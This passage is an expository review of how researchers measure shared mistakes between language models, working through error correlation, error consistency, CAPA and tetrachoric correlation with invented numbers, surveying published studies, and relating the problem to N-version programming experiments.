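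Here too, reducing a whole text to one vector can exaggerate the resemblance. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, scored the answers of 18 models on a scale where 0 means no more alike than random pairs of answers and 1 means as alike as two answers from the same model. The score was 0.905 with one vector per answer, 0.805 when answers were matched sentence by sentence, and 0.341 when exact wording was compared. The sentence-level measure also correlated better with human judgements of meaning (0.61 against 0.42). A factual error is usually confined to one sentence, so a measure that combines all the sentences in an answer is a poor way to look for shared errors.

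### What would show that longer texts produce more shared mistakes

The rise in R² with length was measured on averaged representations, so it doesn't show that models share more mistakes on long documents. Even at a fixed length, similarity between models' representations doesn't reliably predict similarity between their outputs. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, found that the correlation between CKA and disagreement in models' outputs ranged from about zero to 0.58, depending on the models and the task.

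The flat spread that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found does not settle the question either, because of how they break down a model's loss. If $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, then

$$\text{average loss} - E = \text{spread} + (\text{loss of the pooled prediction} - E)$$

The last term contains the errors the models share, which pooling cannot remove. It could grow or shrink as the context gets longer while the spread stays the same. Measuring it would require knowing $E$ at every context length, which researchers can only estimate for natural text.

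Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. A researcher could take a few thousand claims, half of them false, and place each one in documents of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 words, changing only the surrounding text. Models from several developers would judge every claim at every length, reading identical text. The claim's position would also have to vary, so that length isn't confused with distance from the end of the document. The models should give short answers, because step-by-step reasoning can change how much their errors overlap.

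Two models can miss the same false claims more often in longer documents even if their errors are independent. If each misses 10% of the false claims in short documents and 20% in long ones because the task is harder, independent errors would produce joint misses on 1% and 4% of them. Evidence of growing dependence would be a rate of joint misses that increasingly exceeds what the models' separate error rates predict at each length, among claims of similar difficulty.

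## How shared mistakes are measured

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options. A gets 200 wrong and B gets 150 wrong. Both are wrong on 90 questions, and on 54 of those they choose the same wrong option. All the measures below use these invented numbers.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| A wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
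| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 3% of the questions (0.2 × 0.15), or 30. The actual number is three times as high. Researchers score this excess in several ways, which differ mainly in what counts as a shared mistake and how much agreement is attributed to chance.

### Error correlation

Two models answer the same questions, and each answer is scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error correlation ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of scores. Statisticians also call it the phi coefficient, the name Kohli (2026) uses in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* when estimating how many independent votes a panel of judges is worth.

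A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The covariance here is the joint error rate minus the rate expected under independence, 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06. A list in which a share $p$ of the entries are ones has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.4 for A and about 0.357 for B. So

$$\rho = \frac{0.09 - 0.03}{0.4 \times 0.357} \approx 0.42$$

Call the two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the two standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. Rearranging the same formula then gives the joint error rate:

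$$\text{joint error} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

In the example, this is 0.03 from independence plus 0.06 from correlation. The identity holds exactly, whatever the reason for the models' errors. Gorbett and colleagues apply it only to false claims, so $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and the result is the rate of false agreement.

A more diverse checker may have a lower error correlation but a higher error rate. Suppose we replace A with a model that gets 400 questions wrong but whose errors correlate with B's at only 0.25, down from 0.42. The joint error rate becomes 0.06 + 0.044, or about 104 questions that both models get wrong, up from 90.

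Given their error rates, A and B could share anywhere from none to all 150 of B's errors. Putting 0 and 150 into the formula gives a minimum ρ of −0.21 and a maximum of 0.84 for this pair. The actual ρ, 0.42, is half the maximum. Gorbett and colleagues report this fraction as the normalised correlation.

The upper limit can be much lower when one model is far more accurate than the other. Suppose one model gets 50 questions wrong and another gets 400 wrong, including all of those 50. Their error correlation is only 0.28, lower than for A and B, but the weaker model can't catch any of the stronger model's mistakes. The normalised correlation is 1, which reflects this problem much better.

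Someone who uses A to check B may simply want to know how many of B's errors A would expose by disagreeing. For checkers that only accept or reject, Gorbett and colleagues calculate the share as

$$1 - \frac{\text{joint error}}{\min(p_1, p_2)} = 1 - \frac{0.09}{0.15} = 40\%$$

The denominator is the error rate of the more accurate model, here B. A is right on 60 of the 150 questions that B gets wrong. With four options, the models also disagree on the 36 questions where they choose different wrong answers, so they disagree on 96 of B's 150 errors, or 64%. Disagreement on those 36 questions shows only that something is wrong, since neither model has the right answer. A also disagrees with B on 110 questions that B answered correctly, so more than half of the disagreements would be false alarms.

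Some tasks have no clear right or wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. Two models that overrate the same candidates then have a positive correlation. This method assumes the human rating is correct, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful for such a subjective task.

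### Agreement when both models are wrong

The error correlation does not depend on whether A and B chose the same wrong option. For multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues therefore measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the example, A and B did so on 54 of their 90 joint errors, or 60%.

If the models picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree on a third of the joint errors, or 30 questions. This baseline falls as the number of options rises. On one of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, more than 80% of the questions have ten options, and random guessing among the wrong ones would give 12.7% agreement. An agreement rate of 40% would be far above chance on that leaderboard but only slightly above it on a four-option test.

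Wrong options are rarely equally tempting. A test writer may include one that results from a common calculation error and another that hardly anyone would choose. Tieman and Markou (2026) found in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that two models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as they would under random guessing.

They estimate the baseline from the other models in their study. Suppose that ten wrong answers from other models to one question are split 7, 2 and 1 among the three wrong options. The probability that two of these answers, drawn at random, are the same is

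$$\frac{7 \times 6 + 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0}{10 \times 9} \approx 49\%$$

If that were typical of the test, the 60% agreement between A and B would be only moderately higher than the agreement between any two models that are both wrong.

This baseline helps show whether A and B resemble each other more than other models do, but it is less useful for deciding whether A can check B. If every model chooses the same tempting wrong answer, Tieman and Markou's correction counts that agreement as chance, but A will still approve the answer when B gives it. The uncorrected 60% is more relevant to that decision.

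Even the uncorrected figure does not measure how often both models are wrong. A pair with 10 joint errors and a pair with 300 could both score 60%, although the second pair would let through far more wrong answers. The figure is also unreliable when there are few joint errors. With 90 joint errors, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%.

Tieman and Markou deal with the first problem by starting from all the questions that at least one model gets wrong. There are 260 of these in the example. Both models are wrong on 90 of them (35%) and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 90, which is 54 of the 260, or 21%. Because a model may answer differently when asked again, Tieman and Markou asked every model each question five times and compared all 25 pairs of answers for each pair of models.

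### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether image-recognition programs and people make mistakes on the same pictures. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

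In the example, A and B are both right on 740 questions and both wrong on 90, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ = 0.83. Independent models with the same accuracies would match on 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71 of the questions. Error consistency is therefore 0.12/0.29 ≈ 0.41. A score of 0 means the errors overlap as much as they would by chance, and 1 means the models are wrong on exactly the same questions.

This is nearly the same as the error correlation of 0.42. Both measures use the same right-or-wrong records, and they are equal when two models have the same error rate. Kohli prefers the correlation because measures like κ mix up dependence with how common errors are, but Geirhos and colleagues reject the correlation as a measure of agreement. The choice hardly matters for models of similar accuracy, but for the pair with 50 and 400 errors, error consistency is 0.15, about half the correlation.

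Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the score in terms of copying. Two equally accurate models would have an error consistency of 0.4 if the second copied the first on 40% of the questions and answered independently on the rest. When their accuracies differ, the score also reflects that difference. For example, if only one model makes errors, error consistency is 0 no matter how many it makes. If neither makes any errors, the formula divides by zero.

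Klein and colleagues also show that the score is noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, and wider for models that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For A and B, with 1,000 questions, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 0.34 to 0.49. So if one pair scores 0.41 and another scores 0.45, the difference could easily be noise.

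Bootstrapping can be used to estimate the uncertainty in a test score. It involves drawing questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculating the score. Repeating this many times shows how much the score depends on which questions happened to be on the test. The same procedure works for the error correlation, provided that both models' results for each question are kept together.

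Error consistency, like the correlation, does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. Two models that are wrong on the same half of the questions score 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option.

### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to correct this. CAPA has the same form as error consistency but computes both $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ differently.

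The observed agreement now counts only identical answers. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to the options, when these are available. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average the sums over all questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

This is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

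$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2) \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{k-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and $k$ is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers match if each model spreads them evenly over the wrong options.

When the probabilities are missing, Goel and colleagues assign 1 to the option a model chose and 0 to the rest. A and B gave the same answer on 740 + 54 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.794. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.69, and CAPA comes to

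$$\frac{0.794 - 0.69}{1 - 0.69} \approx 0.34$$

CAPA without probabilities is lower than the error consistency of 0.41 because it does not count the 36 questions with different wrong answers as agreement. If every question had only two options, two wrong answers would always match, and the two measures would be equal.

Goel and colleagues use two yes-or-no questions to show how including the models' probabilities changes the measured similarity. Both models prefer "yes" on both questions, which is right for the first and wrong for the second, so their error consistency is 1. One model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, while the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. With these probabilities, the observed agreement is 0.61 and the expected agreement is 0.505, so CAPA is only 0.21.

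Using probabilities this way can also hide similarity between models. If two identical copies of a model give 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the three others on every question, the observed agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Real models are surer of some answers than others, which would raise the score for identical copies. Even so, two models can have a low CAPA because they are unsure rather than because they are different.

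CAPA also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which Tieman and Markou found to be false. For A and B, replacing the 1/3 with the 49% from the earlier example lowers the score only from 0.34 to 0.33, because independent models this accurate would rarely both be wrong. On a test where both models get half the questions wrong, the same change would raise the expected agreement from 0.33 to 0.37.

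### Tetrachoric correlation

Some researchers want to predict how a whole group of models will fail, and for this they often use a model with hidden scores. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each language model $j$ a score for each question:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\,U + \sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_j$$

Here $U$ is the same for every model, and we can think of it as how hard the question is for models in general, while $\xi_j$ is specific to model $j$. Both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and so does the model's score $Z_j$, which combines them. A model gets the question wrong when its score crosses a threshold that depends on how often that model errs. Any two models' scores have a correlation of $r$, because $U$ is the only part they share.

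Researchers can observe whether each answer was right, but not these scores. The tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, is the value of $r$ that would produce the observed table of right and wrong answers.

To match A's error rate of 20%, its threshold must be 0.84, since a standard normal variable exceeds that value 20% of the time. B's threshold is 1.04. The remaining step is to find the $r$ that gives 90 joint errors, which a computer does by trial and error:

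| Correlation between the hidden scores | Predicted joint errors |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.42 | 63 |
| 0.68 | 90 |
| 1 | 150 |

The tetrachoric correlation is therefore about 0.68, while the ordinary correlation between the same models' errors is 0.42. Both values are correct, but they measure different things and aren't interchangeable. Using 0.42 in the hidden-score model gives 63 joint errors instead of 90, and using 0.68 in the joint-error identity gives 127.

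The gap becomes much larger when the hidden-score model has to predict joint failures in a big group. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. Using the average ordinary correlation of 0.53, the hidden-score model predicted that all 67 would fail together on 0.16% of the problems. Using the correct input, the average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78, it predicted 2.1%. The observed rate was 5.2%, about 32 times the first prediction and 2.5 times the second. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used the ordinary correlation. The remaining gap concerns failures of the whole group, which correlations between pairs can't fully describe.

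Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, chose the tetrachoric correlation for another reason. They asked models whether they could answer a question, yes or no. If one model says yes much more readily than another, the ordinary correlation between their replies can be very low even when both rank the questions identically by difficulty. The pair with 50 and 400 errors is a similar case. Whenever those two models differ, the one with 400 errors is wrong, so their tetrachoric correlation is 1 even though the ordinary one is 0.28.

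These results assume that the hidden scores are normally distributed, but data from one pair of language models cannot test this. The hidden-score model has two adjustable thresholds and one adjustable correlation, so it can reproduce any two-by-two table exactly. Data from more language models can contradict the assumption. On two of their six benchmarks, Moran and Whiting found sets of pairwise correlations that would give some weighted sum of the hidden scores a negative variance, which is impossible. They took this as a sign that the normality assumption had failed, and treated the results for those benchmarks as exploratory. Chen's correlations have the same defect and had to be adjusted before they could be used to simulate all 67 language models together.

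### Choosing a measure

All these measures need an answer key, although researchers can find some limits on shared error without one. Mistakes in the key can make models look more alike than they are. If the key is wrong on 20 of the 1,000 questions and both A and B gave the true answer to all 20, those correct answers count as shared mistakes. With a corrected key, A has 180 errors and B has 130. Both are wrong on 70 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 34 of those. The error correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.36, and agreement when both are wrong falls from 60% to 49%.

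The simplest counts are often the most informative for deciding whether to use one model to check another: the number of questions both models get wrong, and the number of those on which they give the same wrong answer. The other measures are more useful for comparing pairs of models or predicting how a larger group will behave.

| Measure | Example | What it answers | Data needed | How it can mislead |
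|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.42 | Do the models fail on the same questions more than their error rates predict? | Right-or-wrong records on the same questions | Can be low even if one model shares all the other's errors; questions that are hard for every model raise it |
| Share of B's errors exposed | 40%, or 64% with different wrong answers | How many of B's errors would A reveal by disagreeing? | Right-or-wrong records, plus the chosen options for the higher figure | Leaves out false alarms |
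| Agreement when both wrong | 60% | When both fail, how often do they give the same answer? | Chosen options and an answer key | Leaves out how often both fail; one tempting option can raise it |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.41 | How far does the overlap in right and wrong answers exceed chance? | Right-or-wrong records on the same questions | Treats different wrong answers as agreement; falls when accuracies differ |
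| CAPA | 0.34 | How far does agreement on answers exceed chance, given the models' accuracy? | Chosen options or their probabilities, and an answer key | Can be low for similar models that are unsure; assumes all wrong options are equally tempting |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.68 | How closely related are the hidden scores that would produce these errors? | Right-or-wrong records and an assumption of normal scores | Overstates joint errors if used in place of ρ; one pair cannot test the assumption |

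## How often different models make the same mistakes

In most published comparisons, language models from different companies share more mistakes than they would by chance. How many more depends on the test, the models and how chance is defined.

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using three sets of answers. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models answering 14,042. For the third set, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fit each of 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs.

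On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with a third for random guessing. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than random guessing would predict. Comparing two typical Helm models would therefore show no disagreement on six out of ten questions that both got wrong. Some of the excess agreement comes from tempting wrong options, which the random baseline doesn't account for.

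A few pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, unsurprisingly, since one is a version of the other that can also process images. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87%. They were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A buyer who paired them as independent checks because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

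*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, found the same pattern among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, Bradley calculated how many standard deviations their agreement on wrong answers was above the level expected from random guessing. The lowest score was 3 and the median was 13, so chance can't explain the agreement. But these scores don't measure how large the agreement is, because they also grow with the number of questions both models got wrong, which was about 4,600 for the median pair. With that many shared errors, a score of 13 means the models agreed only about 6 percentage points more often than chance. That is far less than the 30 points Kim and colleagues found on what appears to be the same test, and it isn't clear why.

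There were 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong. On these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly between 23%, about what random guessing would produce, and 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Six of these seven questions were flawed, because the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional.

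### Do more accurate models share more mistakes?

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. It estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The table shows how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, calculated from the regression's coefficients.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
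| Added if they come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if they have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not available |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Accurate models agree more with each other, and this isn't just because the best models come from the same few companies. On Helm, choosing two accurate models raised agreement much more than choosing two from the same company. Models of similar size also agreed more. These characteristics explained only 34% of the differences in agreement between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm, so a buyer can't reliably use two models' descriptions to predict how alike they are.

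Accurate models can make fewer shared mistakes in total even if they agree more often when both are wrong. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 40% of questions and agree on 52% of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 10% and agree on 74% of those. The weak pair gives the same wrong answer on about 21% of all questions and the strong pair on about 7%. The strong pair is the better choice, but when both of its models are wrong, comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the error.

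Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond what two models' accuracies would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, then calculated each model's average similarity to models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects, and the trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions.

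CAPA could produce some of this trend by itself, because it gives low scores to models that are unsure of their answers, and weaker models may be less sure. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends when they repeated their main analyses with other measures, which makes this explanation less likely. A more serious limitation is that their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two results don't fully confirm each other. Kim and colleagues' Helm data do provide separate support.

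Both studies appeared in 2025 and tested models that are now old. One possible reason for the trend is that models stop missing easy questions as they improve, so a larger share of the questions they still miss may be misleading or have wrong answer keys. This explanation would apply to any generation of models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being closer to correct.

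### Measurements on newer models

Chen's measurements from June 2026 include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with cheaper and older models. They use the error correlation ρ, which does not depend on which wrong answer the models give.

| Test | Models | Questions | Average ρ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 0.53 |
| Mix of four easier tests | 15 | 480 | 0.46 |
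| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 200 | 0.38 |
| Programming problems | 18 | 63 | 0.27 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 52 | 130 | 0.25 |

If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. Even the lowest of these correlations, 0.25, doubles that to 8%, and a correlation of 0.53 raises it to about 12.5%.

Choosing models from different families hardly lowered the correlation. On the mix of easier tests, it was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

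A second model is a better check than the same model asked again. In one of Chen's comparisons, repeated answers from the best single model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy averaged 0.42. In an extreme case, Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, leaving out the passage that contained the answer and shuffling the options. On three of the nine, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

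Tieman and Markou (September 2026) tested 38 models from 20 providers, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On their measure of shared wrong answers, which corrects for tempting options, 0 means no more than chance predicts and 1 means complete agreement on wrong answers. The fifth of model pairs whose answers to unrelated prompts were most similar in structure averaged 0.167. The least similar fifth averaged 0.086, which is still above chance. The measure doesn't correct for differences in question difficulty, so part of the excess may come from hard questions that most models miss.

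On obscure subjects, several models can often give the same wrong answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems. All four answered wrongly on 172 of the 3,000 items, or 5.7%. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is barely better than a coin flip. If the models are noticeably more accurate than that, their errors must fall on the same items more often than chance would produce.

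None of these studies measured shared errors among GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which are newer. Applying the figures to these models assumes that they are as similar to each other as earlier models were.

### Estimates, forecasts and ratings

When answers are numbers, researchers usually subtract the true value from each model's answer and correlate the differences. This can make models look much more alike than they are. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen, and each picks a random probability between 0 and 1 for every event. Whenever an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and whenever it doesn't, both are too high. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and that of each set of forecasts is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

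$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

even though the forecasts themselves are unrelated.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Without questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data, the correlation was 0.78. The paper concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one. But if it measures error as the difference between forecast and outcome, random forecasts could produce a correlation almost as high, so the 0.77 alone wouldn't justify that conclusion. The paper also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from a separate 2014 study and may not be comparable.

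*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities that can range over many orders of magnitude. It averaged each model's answers to the same question and found that errors correlated at 0.83 between pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and methods less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. Errors could also correlate because all models underestimate large quantities and overestimate small ones. Removing that trend still left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, so the models were also wrong in the same direction on particular questions.

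Those figures are for averages of many answers. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two from the same model. On three other data sets, the correlation between different models was 0.60, 0.56 and 0.37. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the study found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike than others.

In Kim and colleagues' résumé test, the error correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The researchers rated only 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand, and mistakes in those ratings can look like shared mistakes by the models.

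### Where models fail on different questions

Chen's results on GPQA-Diamond are the clearest example of models failing on different questions. The average correlation was only 0.25, and for each question, at least one of the 52 models answered correctly. With four options per question, that would almost certainly happen even if all the models guessed at random. The low correlation is stronger evidence, though it leaves out some of the newest models, for which Chen did not have complete results.

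Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that the same models get right or wrong together. Such groups would appear if some models lacked a piece of knowledge that several questions require. Across 24 models, Ali found little grouping beyond what would follow from some models being better overall. The largest remaining pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali then rotated the answer options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every position. A marginal excess of grouping remained, which Ali linked to the same small model and two pairs of near-duplicate models.

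Ali's result is compatible with the correlations Chen found. Ali's method compares which models succeed on each question, after adjusting for how hard the question is for models in general. If all 24 models failed on the same hard questions, those failures would count toward Chen's correlation but not as shared structure in Ali's analysis. Ali's result suggests that the models don't fall into distinct groups with their own blind spots. If so, a buyer would gain little by looking for a model with the opposite blind spots, and any model might miss the hard questions.

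In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results. They had 47 people rate how closely ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched expert reference answers. Among eight of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, deviations from the reference answers had an average correlation of 0.90 across questions. Claude and Gemini came much closer to the reference answers, and their deviations had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with those of the other eight.

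The 0.90 and the 0.12 are weak evidence about shared mistakes, because the raters judged how closely each answer resembled one particular answer, and an open-ended question can have several good ones. An answer with no errors could score badly because it was organised differently or left out a detail. Claude and Gemini may therefore not be as good a pair of checkers as they first appear.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

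Models also often give similar answers to requests that have no single correct answer, such as writing a motto or suggesting a name. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every request 50 times. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent whole texts.

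Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.81 and used several identical phrases when describing a line of phone cases. For each request, the researchers picked out the 50 most similar answers from the 1,250 that the 25 models gave. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive way of answering.

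For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this is too low a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will be similar even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the apparent resemblance comes from answering the same request.

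Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61%, but their pairs were repeated answers from the same model, so that figure shows how repetitive individual models are more than how much they resemble each other. The average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71, roughly the level of answers with different ideas, to 0.82, moderately above it.

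Reading models' answers gives clearer evidence of convergence than measuring vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, compared with 90.2% of answers from 43 older models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so these figures exaggerate the general pattern. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose it, so it isn't known whether the models are less varied than human writers.

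Models that write alike need not make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou compared how similar their 38 models' open-ended answers were in meaning with how often the models gave the same wrong answers on the benchmarks. With one method of measuring meaning, they found no relation. The fifth of pairs with the most similar answers scored 0.141 for shared errors, and the fifth with the least similar answers scored 0.139. With two stronger methods, pairs with less similar answers did share fewer errors, but this relation disappeared after they accounted for similarity in the structure of the answers.

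## Why models make the same mistakes

Two language models may give the same wrong answer because they learned the same falsehood, or because the question is hard regardless of their training text. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the versions decides each result. The method works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

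### Hard questions are enough to correlate errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working separately does not make failures independent. They considered everyone who might write a given program and let $\theta(x)$ be the share whose version would fail on input $x$. Suppose we pick two of these programmers at random, and they never communicate. On any particular input their versions fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

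$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The first term is the joint failure rate that independence would predict. The second is the extra joint failure that arises because some inputs are harder than others.

The same formula applies to language models answering questions. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of error on each question in one half of a set and an 18% chance on each question in the other half. Each model is then wrong on 10% of the questions. If the models' errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 1%. The actual figure is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², or 1.64%. For three models it is 0.29%, nearly three times the 0.1% expected under independence.

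Neither model influences the other here. When the first model is wrong, the question is probably hard, since nine tenths of its mistakes are in the hard half. The chance that the second model is also wrong therefore rises from 10% to 16.4%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input that occurs is equally hard, a condition hardly any real test could meet.

In this example the error correlation is only 0.07, well below the 0.25 to 0.53 that Chen measured. But larger differences in difficulty between questions can produce much higher correlations. If two models never failed on 83% of the questions and failed independently 58% of the time on the rest, each would be wrong on about 10% overall, and their error correlation would be 0.53. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the models share anything beyond the test.

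### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested with human programmers whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote the same anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

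Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

The common faults Knight and Leveson had found by then all appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' courses don't explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Two of the programs with this fault used different algorithms, and it caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other. Every input that made the second program fail also made the first fail.

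Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips but leave the misunderstandings that programmers share. They did not think the specification was to blame.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They had 23 models each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

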